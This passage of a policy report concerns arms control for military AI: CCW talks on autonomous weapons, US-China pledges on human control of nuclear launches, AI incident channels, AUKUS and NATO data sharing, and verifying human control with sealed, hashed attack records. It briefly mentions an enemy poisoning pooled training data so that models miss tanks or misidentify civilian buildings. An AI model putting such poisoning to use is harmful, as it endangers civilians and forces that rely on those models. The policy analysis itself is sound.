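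Russia considers it counterproductive to discuss autonomous weapons anywhere but the CCW, where it can block a decision. Supporters of a treaty worry that their text will be cut there, and Belgium's delegate warned of a "deleting through consensus spree". They could move the talks to the General Assembly or outside the UN, as the states that banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 did. Most have stayed because the major military powers take part in the CCW.

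### Marijan's framework

Marijan's distinction between internal and external transparency helps explain why governments can endorse openness in principle but reveal so little. Her framework starts with transparency inside the armed forces and covers a system's whole life cycle. During development, a defence ministry would document the data it used and consider how an enemy might defeat the system. It would test civilian software more strictly than the original developer had and require contractors to report known limitations. It would also have to check those reports, because a company can tailor its own certification to make a product look good.

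Operators would learn how the system reaches its conclusions and how its display might nudge them towards a decision. For any use of force, Marijan wants the display to show what the system is doing in real time. After each software update, the ministry would reassess the system's performance and make clear who was responsible for it. A system that had worked well in Ukraine would need new approval before the army used it in a desert.

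The external part of the framework consists of binding international limits, supported by exchanges of information between states. Marijan cites a 2015 proposal by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that CCW members share their procedures for deploying weapons and the type of human control in each system. That would have gone further than the one voluntary exchange in the December 2025 draft. She does not expect states to share much about how they certify their systems, and hopes instead for a satisfactory level of "translucency" in the uses that matter most for global security.

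Good internal records would be useful if states later agreed to further measures, since a government cannot show others the results of a test it never documented. But the framework gives other states no way to find out whether the internal work took place. Some records, such as a list of the conditions in which an army had approved a drone for use, would also be risky to publish.

### Does fear of helping the enemy explain the deadlock?

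Tsagas argues that agreement is blocked by states' fear that a less scrupulous enemy will take advantage if they restrict their own forces. Disclosure is not his main subject. He quotes the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, who called this a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side gains by breaking an agreement whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both kept it. Tsagas also thinks that governments resist defining autonomous weapons because accepting a definition could restrict their armed forces.

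The public record supports this version of the claim better than one based on exposure. States that feared only exposure should have been willing to accept binding rules without inspection, which would reveal almost nothing. The CCW draft was close to such a set of rules, yet Russia and the United States still did not want it to become binding. American votes at the General Assembly are further evidence. The United States supported a 2024 resolution that set up two days of consultations on autonomous weapons, but in 2025 it opposed one that merely encouraged further exchanges. The demand for information had not grown, so it cannot explain the change. Bruun and colleagues suggest that the likely reasons include the new US administration, rising geopolitical tension and objections to the wording.

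However, states' silence about exposure is weak evidence that they do not fear it. Governments have no need to object to inspections that nobody has proposed. Diplomats who need every member's agreement may leave inspections out of a draft because they already know that some members would refuse. The December draft's references to national security and commercial secrecy suggest that its drafters had such objections in mind. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's bargaining model, the talks stalled over whether to make a deal, before anyone tested how much openness the parties could tolerate.

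The risk of exposure could still discourage agreement indirectly. If inspection is too dangerous to accept, neither side can be sure that the other is holding back, and refusing limits looks safer. A government that would like limits but doubts that others would respect them may reason this way. Russia, however, says it sees no need for the limits and expects the weapons to be beneficial, so better verification would give it no new reason to agree.

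### The case for rules without verification

Rules can be useful even without inspections. Many of the arms agreements that Wan and colleagues examined had no oversight, and much of the law of war depends on armed forces policing themselves. Belgium's delegate told the group in March 2026 that military commanders want a clear framework because they will be accountable if a weapon goes wrong, and that developers and arms companies want guidance to reduce their legal risks. Commanders who intend to obey the law can use such guidance without a foreign inspector. The December draft, for example, would have advised them to limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks that a system could make by itself.

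Common rules can also raise standards over time. Ukraine argued that the CCW text could strengthen legal reviews as an international standard, whatever legal form the text took. Campaigners hope willing states will adopt a ban and then pressure the rest to join. Stern notes that this largely worked for anti-personnel mines. However, the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left it.

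Diplomats objected in 2021 that a ban would be of little use if dozens of countries without autonomous weapons joined and the countries developing them stayed out. Violations would also be harder to identify than they are with mines. A mine leaves fragments and injuries that investigators can recognise, so other governments and the press can identify a violation, but a missile leaves the same wreckage whether a person or a program chose its target.

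Journalists reported that the Israeli military was using AI to generate targets in Gaza. Israel replied that it was not using AI to select targets without human involvement, but gave little information about how the systems worked. Marijan notes that these assurances did not satisfy critics. An agreed rule on human control would have given both sides a shared standard for arguing about Israel's conduct, but outsiders would still have lacked the evidence to judge whether Israel met it.

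Rules without verification are most likely to hold where a state has its own reasons to comply. Ukraine's delegate observed that any responsible user wants a weapon to be reliable and predictable, so a ban on wildly unpredictable weapons would be easy for most armies to follow but would change little. A rule that a person must approve every attack would change much more, because it could slow an army down or leave its drones useless when the enemy jams their radio links. A state would be tempted to break that rule in the situations where its rival was least able to detect the violation.

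Nuclear weapons may be an exception. Marijan cites Ioana Puscas of the UN's disarmament research institute, who suggests that states begin by limiting AI where the danger is exceptionally high, as with nuclear weapons. The UN secretary-general has urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, will make any decision to use nuclear weapons. A government has strong reasons of its own not to let software start a nuclear war by mistake, so its rivals can put some trust in such a promise without inspecting its command systems.

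## The United States and China: human control without inspection

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in War on the Rocks, 2026). The Chinese government's summary of the meeting repeated the point, according to a Vietnamese news report, *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì* (Báo Gia Lai). Neither government offered the other any way to check that it was keeping this commitment. In 2026 they added a dialogue, a channel for reporting incidents and an oral understanding about other military decisions, again without inspection.

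### What the two governments say they agreed

Officials from the two countries held talks on AI in Switzerland in May 2024, then went more than two years without another official round (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). In May 2026 Xi and President Donald Trump agreed in Beijing to start a new dialogue. According to an analysis from Fudan University, trade negotiators were its main coordinators, and it would probably lean towards export controls and other trade matters.

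The details came with Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The Chinese foreign ministry's list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), includes an AI dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". It adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes the same dialogue and channel but calls the technology "Super Intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's name for all AI. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term, but the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

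The governments differed more on human control. War on the Rocks quotes a Chinese readout of the leaders' meeting as affirming that "AI must be kept under human control", but the ministry's list of eight agreed outcomes does not include this. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He was also reluctant to share information, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

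Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) also quotes him as ruling out autonomy for "major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying elsewhere in the interview that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

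No written statement from the talks contains this understanding on military AI, according to VOA, so it rests on Bessent's word. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, also approved a joint declaration that day, which promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but sets no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

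His versions of the rule also differ in scope. A rule about "any" military decision would cover a drone's choice of target. A rule about launching major operations might let one officer send out a hundred drones that choose their own targets. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* notes that the governments have not explained how anyone would monitor compliance and still have to decide which operations count as major.

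### What it would take to verify the nuclear pledge

The 2024 pledge is narrower and clearer, but verifying it would require tracing a decision from the first warning of an attack to the crew that launches a missile.

| Part of the command system | What an inspector would need to establish | What else the inspector would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Early-warning sensors and software | An alert cannot start a launch by itself | Which attacks the system would miss or notice late |
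| Software that advises leaders | People have the time and information to reject its advice | War plans and likely targets |
| Authorisation of a launch | Only a person can issue a valid order | Who holds authority, and how forces recognise an order |
| Communications with the forces | No program can create or alter an order | Which links to cut, jam or imitate |
| Launchers and crews | A person has to act before a weapon leaves | How ready the forces are, and where they hide |
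| Backup arrangements | Nothing launches automatically if the leaders die | Whether killing the leaders would prevent retaliation |

The backup arrangements would be the hardest to inspect. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre note in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the American think tank CNAS, that Perimeter reportedly worked as a semi-automatic "dead hand". An inspector who wanted to rule out such a system would have to search the whole network, because the owner could hide it anywhere, and one innocent-looking link between a sensor and a transmitter might be enough to make it work.

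Neither state could safely allow that search. Knowing how orders reach the missiles would help an enemy plan a first strike that left nobody able to retaliate. Even an inspector who reported only "no automatic launch" could do harm, because this might encourage a rival to target the leadership unless the rival also knew that surviving crews could retaliate. China probably has more reason to refuse, because it has far fewer weapons than the United States and needs a larger share of them to survive an attack.

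An inspector would also have to judge whether a human had really made the decision. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of an American nuclear attack was a false alarm. An officer in his position today might see a recommended response on a screen and have only minutes to disagree with it. War on the Rocks notes that some language models lean towards nuclear options in simulated crises. An officer who approved such a recommendation without understanding it would still have technically complied with the pledge. An inspector would need to watch crews in exercises to find out how often that would happen, and those exercises are as secret as the equipment.

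### Why the pledge may still be useful

Horowitz and Scharre argue that cheating on a pledge like this would do the other side little harm, since most governments would sign only if they already meant to keep people in charge of nuclear launches. American officers supported human control well before 2024. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, rejected an American "dead hand", an automated system for nuclear retaliation, in 2019. A president who agreed with him would keep human control whatever China did.

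The argument is sound about military advantage but not about accidents. If either country secretly automated its launches and the software misread a satellite signal, the other country would suffer the attack. A secret system cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know about it, but it could reassure its owner's leaders that retaliation was certain, so that they felt less pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that a ban on dead hands could make a government that fears losing its leaders quicker to strike first, and that such a government might sign the pledge and cheat.

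A public promise can also strengthen officials who want to keep it. An official who opposes automating part of the launch process can cite the president's commitment. This may matter more over time, because both countries show signs of using AI more deeply in nuclear and related systems, as Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute observed in February 2026. She still described the pledge as an important point of agreement.

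The Shenzhen understanding has less in its favor, because waiting for a person to decide can slow a force down in conventional fighting. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He also thinks that without clear rules on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations.

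### Measures that expose less

Governments can reduce some of these dangers without opening their command systems to inspection. According to War on the Rocks, the dialogue and incident channel are confidence-building measures, and the great powers have shown little interest in arms control since New START expired.

Horowitz and Scharre offered a longer list of measures in 2021, as ideas to examine rather than recommendations. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published further proposals shortly before the Washington summit, which are described in the Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Both had taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The last column of the table below is mostly inference, since governments have tried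 few of these measures.

| Proposal | Proposed by | What a rival would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Keep crews on aircraft and submarines that carry nuclear weapons | Horowitz and Scharre | Which future weapons the state has given up |
| Agree how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near other forces | Horowitz and Scharre | How they will react when someone approaches |
| Mark vehicles to show how autonomous they are | Horowitz and Scharre | Which vehicles to jam and which to provoke |
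| Keep autonomous systems out of agreed areas | Horowitz and Scharre | Where it will not meet them |
| Publish how the armed forces test AI | Horowitz and Scharre | Good testing methods, but not results |
| Let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear command or strategic infrastructure | Sisson | Very little |
| Protect energy, finance and healthcare systems from such attacks | Jiang | Possibly which systems matter most, if the state names them |
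| Define "meaningful human control" together | Jiang | How much autonomy the state wants to keep |
| Open a military hotline for AI incidents | Jiang | Whatever each message contains |

Rules of behaviour are easier to check than most limits on software, because other navies can see whether an uncrewed ship fires first or comes too close without seeing its code. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that a state could announce such a rule by itself, for example that its autonomous ships will fire only if fired upon. An enemy would then know that it could approach safely, and might use this to jam or seize a ship. Rules also fail when obeying them becomes too dangerous. Before the First World War, the law required warships to protect the crews of merchant ships they captured, but a submarine that surfaced to do so risked being sunk.

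Markings are harder to trust, because a state can paint anything on a drone. They are also hard to design for a drone with several modes, since even trained operators have sometimes misunderstood what their own automated systems were doing.

Sharing test methods carries a less obvious risk. Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Horowitz and Scharre warn that a rival could use such knowledge to build more effective weapons. A government has to decide whether it fears an enemy drone that works well more than one that malfunctions. Horowitz and Scharre suggest describing test procedures only in general terms, without technical detail.

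The main weakness of the existing statements is that both countries could use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy. Jiang's proposal for a shared definition addresses this. Negotiating the definition would reveal something about each side's plans, but far less than an inspection would.

### What a malfunction notice gives away

The security risk of an incident channel depends on what its messages disclose. Suppose an uncrewed American patrol boat in the South China Sea leaves its planned route and heads towards Chinese warships. An American officer uses the channel to report the boat's position, say that nobody ordered the approach, and ask the ships to keep clear.

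The Chinese navy probably already knows the boat's position, because the warships have radar. The notice reveals that the boat was steering itself, which the navy could not have seen from outside, and confirms that the United States sends autonomous boats to that area. One failure is weak evidence of how reliable the boats are.

The Chinese navy could learn more from a series of notices. If it counts 200 patrols in a year and receives four notices, it can estimate that about 2% of patrols go wrong, with a plausible range of roughly 0.5% to 5%. It also knows what its own ships were doing each time. Suppose they were testing a radio jammer during one patrol in ten, and three of the four malfunctions happened during those tests. If the jammer had no effect, a pattern at least that strong would appear only about once in 270 times, so Chinese engineers would have good reason to suspect that jamming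 makes the boat malfunction. Without the notices, they could still have seen the boats go off course, but could not have distinguished malfunctions from ordered detours.

The officer can avoid part of this by leaving out the boat's model, the cause of the fault and the planned repair, none of which the warships need in order to avoid a clash. Sending notices only when a boat comes close to other vessels would also make the failure rate harder to estimate. But a short notice is less convincing, since a navy that wanted to test Chinese defences could send the same message as an excuse. Inviting the Chinese to disable the boat would be more credible, but they might keep it and study the software. China seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea in 2016.

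For an underwater vehicle, the position might be the most sensitive part of the message. Cyber incidents are even harder to disclose. Jiang imagines one country's defensive AI reacting to suspicious activity, and the other country mistaking the reaction for an attack. If the AI had entered a foreign military network, a notice would reveal to the network's owner that someone had found a way in, and the owner's engineers would close the gap. Officials would be tempted to say nothing and hope that nobody noticed. A warning about a private company's runaway AI agent would usually give away fewer military secrets. Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* reports that the September talks in New York put uncontrollable agents on the list of threats that need shared protocols. The channel may therefore prove more useful for civilian incidents than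 for military ones.

### Lessons from hotlines, ships and troop reports

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Washington used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. The two countries later added centres for reducing nuclear risk, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' role to cyber crises. President Barack Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. A hotline exposes almost nothing, because the sender chooses each message, but it works only if the other side answers.

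Chinese officials refused to take American calls in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed US territory and the United States accused China of spying. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, there might be only minutes to respond. A new channel would therefore need officers who are allowed to answer before they receive instructions. In mid-November 2026, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

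The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 is the usual model for rules on autonomous systems. It restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between American and Soviet ships, and the two navies met regularly to discuss problems. Horowitz and Scharre cautiously credit it with reducing accidental escalation. The United States and China already have similar agreements from 1998 and 2014, yet their ships and aircraft still have dangerous encounters. The Soviet and American navies mostly wanted to avoid collisions, but in the South China Sea the two sides disagree about who may sail where, and a close approach can be deliberate. Rules against accidents don't prevent deliberate approaches.

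Such measures may still limit the damage. Agreements between China and India on how their troops should behave along their disputed border did not prevent the clashes of 2020. But both sides generally avoided firearms, as the agreements required, which probably reduced the number of deaths.

Under the Vienna Document, last updated in 2011, European and other governments go further than a hotline and share information about their armed forces. This did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine in 2022, and in 2023 Russia announced that it would no longer supply the information. A voluntary measure gives no protection against a government that has decided on war, and that government can stop sharing information when it would be most useful to others. War on the Rocks argues that a departure from the usual pattern can itself be a warning. Russia's 2023 halt came too late to warn of the invasion,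 but if one side suddenly went silent on an AI channel during a crisis, the other would at least know not to assume that an incident was an accident.

### False confidence

A country that relies on unverified pledges could end up worse off. Horowitz and Scharre raise this objection to a code of conduct for military AI. A government that cut its programmes because it believed a rival was doing the same would be exposed if the rival cheated. They think the danger is greater for democracies, whose internal procedures often make them keep their agreements. A misunderstood promise can do similar harm even if nobody cheats. If American officers believed that a person approved every Chinese drone strike, they might treat a software error as a deliberate attack.

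The usual reply is that a pledge does harm only if a government changes its defences because of it. The nuclear pledge requires no such change. Each country can keep its missiles and satellites and continue to distrust the other, while its officials can still cite the promise as a reason to object to automation at home. The incident channel is even safer, because either side can test it. A weekly call would show whether anyone answers, and how quickly, without revealing anything about a weapon.

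The reply is weaker for the Shenzhen understanding, which would require armed forces to give up some speed. If commanders slowed their own decisions because they believed the other side had too, they could lose the opening hours of a war. They would be safer treating the understanding as a statement of intent and planning for an opponent with drones that act without human approval.

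## Sharing data and test results among allies

Even allies as close as Australia, Britain and the United States hesitate to share the data behind their military AI. They worry that a partner will leak the data to an enemy or use it for its own purposes, and that the data will reveal how they gather intelligence. Lin-Greenberg (2020) predicted in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* that AI would make these old worries worse.

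### Why AI makes sharing harder

Intelligence services usually protect their sources by sharing only finished products, such as a briefing that gives the location of a missile site without explaining how they found it. But training a recognition model requires large numbers of the original pictures or intercepted signals, often with the technical details about sensors that the services normally leave out.

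Lin-Greenberg's historical examples show why a state might withhold information even from an ally that poses no military threat to it. During the Vietnam War, American officials thought that communist sympathisers in South Vietnam's forces would pass shared intelligence to the enemy. They also worried that sharing intelligence would reveal American plans that did not match South Vietnam's priorities. More recently, partners shared intelligence with Turkey for the campaign against Islamic State, and Turkey may have used it to target Kurdish forces in Syria.

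Pooling data also endangers the states that receive it. An enemy could break into the least secure member's files and "poison" them by adding false pictures or altering real ones. Every army that trained its models on the pooled data might then miss the enemy's tanks or mistake a civilian building for a military one.

AI could strain joint decisions too, because it speeds up fighting and leaves governments less time to consult. NATO faced a similar problem in 1978, when it concluded that the Soviet Union and its allies needed only 14 days to prepare an attack, down from its earlier estimate of 30. That left NATO's leaders four days to agree on a response instead of a week, so they gave senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures without waiting for political approval. Lin-Greenberg suggests giving commanders similar authority as AI speeds up fighting, although he accepts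 that junior commanders might then use force in ways their governments did not want.

Allies may also disagree about whether to trust a model's output. In a 2018 survey that Lin-Greenberg cites, 13% of respondents in Japan trusted AI, compared with 25% in the United States and 43% in Turkey. Public opinion is only a rough guide to what officers think, but a commander who has to act on recommendations from another country's model will want evidence that it works, so allies have a reason to exchange test results.

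### What the AUKUS partners exchanged

When Lin-Greenberg wrote, allies shared little military AI that researchers could study. The best evidence since then comes from AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States. Pillar I of the partnership is about submarines, and Pillar II covers other advanced technology.

The AUKUS partners held their first AI trial at Upavon in England in April 2023. Drones from the three countries flew as a group to find and track military vehicles. According to the US Department of Defense's *AUKUS Partners Demonstrate Advanced Capabilities Trial*, the partners exchanged models, retrained them in flight and shared "the underpinning data". The Australian Department of Defence (2023) adds that they ran these models on each other's drones.

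The choice of targets probably made this easier. Forces News lists the targets as British tanks and armoured vehicles, an old self-propelled gun that the organisers hired commercially, and a former Eastern Bloc troop carrier. Pictures of these vehicles in an English field reveal nothing about what spy satellites can do. The partners showed that they could exchange models, but not that they would share the intelligence pictures Lin-Greenberg had in mind.

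A 2024 trial at a US Army exercise connected more of the steps in an attack. Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUKUS Tests Autonomous, AI-enabled Sensing Systems* describes a British drone detecting opposing forces and a second drone taking detailed pictures to confirm this. A uniformed "AI officer" at a command post checked the information before an Australian drone carried out a simulated strike. Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon official responsible for trusted AI, said that the partners could now combine any country's data, models and aircraft, and could collect data, retrain a model and test it in under ten hours. But the article describes sharing data for real operations as something the partners hoped to do "one day".

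Work on finding submarines involves more sensitive equipment. In late 2023, according to Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory, British algorithms processed data aboard American patrol aircraft for the first time. By July 2025 an Australian aircraft was running algorithms that the three countries had developed together. The Australian Department of Defence says these analyse data from the partners' sonobuoys, floating sensors that listen for submarines. Sonobuoy data could help an enemy work out how quiet its submarines need to be, so sharing it is better evidence of trust than sharing the pictures from Upavon.

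In a trial called TORVICE, Australia tried to disrupt its American and British partners' robotic vehicles while the vehicles carried out missions such as scouting a route. The UK government says the results will help them withstand electronic warfare, lasers and interference with GPS, but Australia presumably also learned a good deal about how to stop the vehicles.

The official accounts do not say how any of the data or models were classified, or list what each country withheld. Kang (2024), in *AUKUS needs seamless data sharing. Here’s how to get it*, offers some indirect evidence. Each country was moving its own classified work to cloud computers, but the three had no common platform for sharing classified datasets or developing models together. Until then, they had probably arranged exchanges for particular projects rather than shared secrets regularly.

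In March 2026, soldiers from the three AUKUS countries flew as many as six drones at a time on Salisbury Plain, compared with two in earlier exercises, and sent mission data to a shared command hub. An Australian government scientist quoted in the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) said that models had been retrained in the field and exchanged quickly through common standards. According to the UK government, Britain has also used technology from the trials in its own tool, ANVIL, which soldiers can adapt to new targets within 24 hours.

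However, few shared systems have reached ordinary units. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK sets pace on new undersea sensors to detect threats* promises three British-led sensor packages for all three countries' underwater drones from 2027. *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), from the Australian think tank ASPI, warns that successful experiments do not by themselves put equipment in soldiers' hands. It recommends that the partners measure the time from agreeing on a need to first fielding, instead of counting demonstrations.

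### NATO's scores and standards

The risk of a leak rises with the number of countries that hold a secret. Suppose, for illustration, that each country receiving a model has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year would be about 4% if an AUKUS member shared a model with its two partners, and about 47% if a NATO member shared one with the other 31. This difference may help explain why NATO has concentrated on standards and test results, which members can share without handing over their models.

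In 2021 NATO adopted six principles for military AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. It then set up a review board to put them into practice. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) reports that the board began writing a certification standard in February 2023 and was due to finish by the end of that year. But in its revised AI strategy of July 2024, NATO still treated certification as an area where the alliance needed to develop a baseline of good practice. The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology* (updated November 2026) records the start of work on the standard but not its completion.

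NATO has made more progress with test sites. Breaking Defense (2024) noted that the 2021 strategy made only brief suggestions about testing. The 2024 version called for a testing network across the alliance. By then NATO's innovation agency, DIANA, had 182 affiliated test centres in 28 countries. In March 2026 a new range in Latvia held its first test campaign for drones and defences against them. ASDNews (2026) reports that companies from both Ukraine and member states took part.

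UK Defence Journal describes an "innovation badge" based on these ranges. NATO scores a counter-drone system from one to ten on each of several tasks, such as defending a convoy or a border. A government that needs to protect convoys can compare products on that task without receiving their software, but a high score does not show that a system follows the six principles. NATO expected to award the first badges after a test campaign in September 2026, according to Allison.

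NATO has been cautious about pooling data. Under the digital strategy NATO (2026) published in January, members plan to connect their data through "federated" spaces, in which each country keeps control of its own data. Standard labels and access controls would determine who can see each item. The strategy is advisory for national forces until they join a network for a NATO-led operation, when it becomes mandatory. NATO learned the value of common networks in Afghanistan, where more than three dozen countries arrived with computer systems that mostly could not communicate with each other. Planners had to write intelligence-sharing agreements as well as build a shared network.

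### Secrets, licences and ownership

Classification rules work better for documents than for AI models trained on them. Australia marks some material AUSTEO (Australian Eyes Only) to keep it from every other country. The Lowy Institute's *Why “Australian AIs only” is harder than it sounds* considers what happens when Australia trains a model on years of such material and the model becomes better at identifying an adversary's submarines. The files stay secret, but their label does not settle who may use the model. If Australia shared it, a partner could test which submarines it recognised and infer what Australian sensors had recorded, but restricting it as tightly as the files would deny partners the benefit of a joint project.

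Export controls also complicate sharing. American arms-export rules cover technical data as well as weapons, so an American company may need a licence to send a model abroad. In 2024 the United States exempted much of its defence trade with Australia and Britain, but it kept a list of excluded technologies. Even with an exemption, the recipient may still not know what data a model was trained on or how well it was tested. Defense Tech Insights (2024) found that AUKUS demonstrations had exposed gaps in these areas.

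Private ownership can stop a government from sharing even when it wants to. Lin-Greenberg notes that contractors treat much of the data from weapons and sensors as their own and have to "unlock" it before anyone else can use it. An Australian system might combine an American company's model with Australian secrets and servers, but the model would remain mainly subject to US law. The company could also withdraw the model. The Lowy Institute points out that Anthropic regularly retires its models, sometimes within months, and that customers then have to move to a newer one. Test results for the old model would not cover the new one.

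Partners also protect shared material to different standards. Kang proposes that companies reach a set level of cyber security before they can use a common AUKUS platform, perhaps with government money for training. Small firms would find that hardest, though she considers them critical to developing new technology. An analysis on The Republic of Agora (2025) blames many of the problems in American intelligence sharing on Washington itself, including its security barriers and dysfunctional bureaucracy. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 recommendation by US government auditors that the Pentagon create a way to share lessons from its planned command network, which is meant to include allies.

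### Sharing less than the whole system

Allies can avoid some of these obstacles by sharing less. Suppose Britain has a secret set of pictures for testing whether a model can recognise tanks. Australia could send its model to Britain and receive a score, which keeps the pictures secret but gives Britain the model. If Britain sends the pictures instead, Australia keeps its model to itself but sees the pictures and could train the model to pass the test. The two countries could also watch a drone use the model to search for real tanks at a joint range, without exchanging the model or the pictures. This costs more and covers fewer situations, and it still reveals how well the drone performs.

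Under mutual recognition, one government would accept another's certificate instead of testing the system again, provided that both used the same standard and trusted each other's laboratories. NATO's badge is a step towards this, although each country still decides what to buy. Britain and Canada agreed in October 2026 to work on compatible standards "to enable recognition" of good AI security practices, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*. Their agreement is mainly civilian, and sensitive reports will go through existing intelligence channels.

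Governments can also share methods. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency* describes online checklists that the Pentagon was preparing for its own officials and for allies. An ally could use the checklists to test its own models without learning anything about American ones.

It is harder for allies to train a model together without sharing their data. Lin-Greenberg suggests cryptographic methods that would combine allies' secret inputs and release only the result. *Federated Learning for Coalition Operations* (2019), a paper funded by the American and British militaries, applies a method in which each partner trains on its own data and shares only changes to the model. Small groups with a long history of cooperation can share much more. In a 1946 agreement, Britain and the United States promised to give each other raw intercepted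 communications continuously, without waiting for a request. Lin-Greenberg thinks some agreements of this kind may already cover the data AI needs.

### Which arrangements rivals could use

The table compares how the arrangements would work between rivals such as the United States and China. The last column is a judgement, since rivals have not tried these arrangements with military AI.

| Arrangement | What makes it work among allies | Could rivals use it? |
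|---|---|---|
| Exchanging models or raw data | Each partner trusts the others not to leak or misuse them | No |
| Attacking each other's systems | The attacker helps to fix the faults it finds | No |
| Recognising national certificates | Each government trusts the other's laboratory | Only if they run the laboratory together |
| Scoring systems at a joint range | Members need to know which equipment works | Perhaps, for a narrow question |
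| Sharing test methods | Better tests make the whole alliance stronger | Yes, in general terms |

Fighting together gives allies a reason for honesty that no laboratory can provide. If Britain certifies a faulty drone, British soldiers may be fighting beside it when it fails. China would have no such reason to warn the United States about a faulty American drone, and might prefer to keep the fault secret and exploit it in a war. Even a test score could help a rival, because a low score for convoy defence would show it which convoys to attack.

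Allies mostly want to know how well a system works, while rivals in a treaty would also need to know whether it obeys a limit. Rivals could use a joint test range to check this if they agreed beforehand to record only whether a drone fired without an operator's command, and not its accuracy. The result would hold only until the next software change. An ally can tell its partners to repeat the test after an update, but a rival would need its own way to detect the change.

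## Checking human control of armed drones

If a state can check a rival's attacks, it does not have to track every change in the rival's software. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, propose that armed forces keep a sealed record of each attack. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, proposes examining wreckage and other evidence after an attack. Mittelsteadt proposes inspecting the drone itself, but only the parts that release weapons. All three proposals keep most of the software closed to inspectors and suit a rule that a person must order each attack.

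### Sealed records of attacks

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, accept that inspectors have almost no chance of proving that a drone's software lacks an autonomous option. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, concludes that inspectors should instead look for evidence of human control in each attack. An honest state can supply that evidence much more easily than it can prove that its software has no autonomous option.

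The operator's console would record from moments before the operator selects a target until just after the order to fire. The record would include the screen display, video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands. It would also identify the operator and the responsible commander, who might each carry a physical key that the weapon needs to work. Armed forces already routinely record remote-controlled attacks, according to Altmann (2024) in *Verification Is Possible*.

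The owner would keep the record, because it could show an enemy how the drone finds and attacks targets. But the owner could edit the record before showing it to anyone, so Gubrud and Altmann propose sealing it with a cryptographic hash.

### How a hash works

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, called a hash. In an example from Mittelsteadt, a common function called SHA-256 turns the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but even the smallest change to the file gives a completely different one. The hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb3 without a full stop and ef537f25 with one.

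Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash, or to find two files with the same hash. SHA-256 has $2^{256}$ possible hashes, and someone who wanted two matching files would have to hash about $2^{128}$ files. At $10^{21}$ hashes a second, that would take roughly ten billion years.

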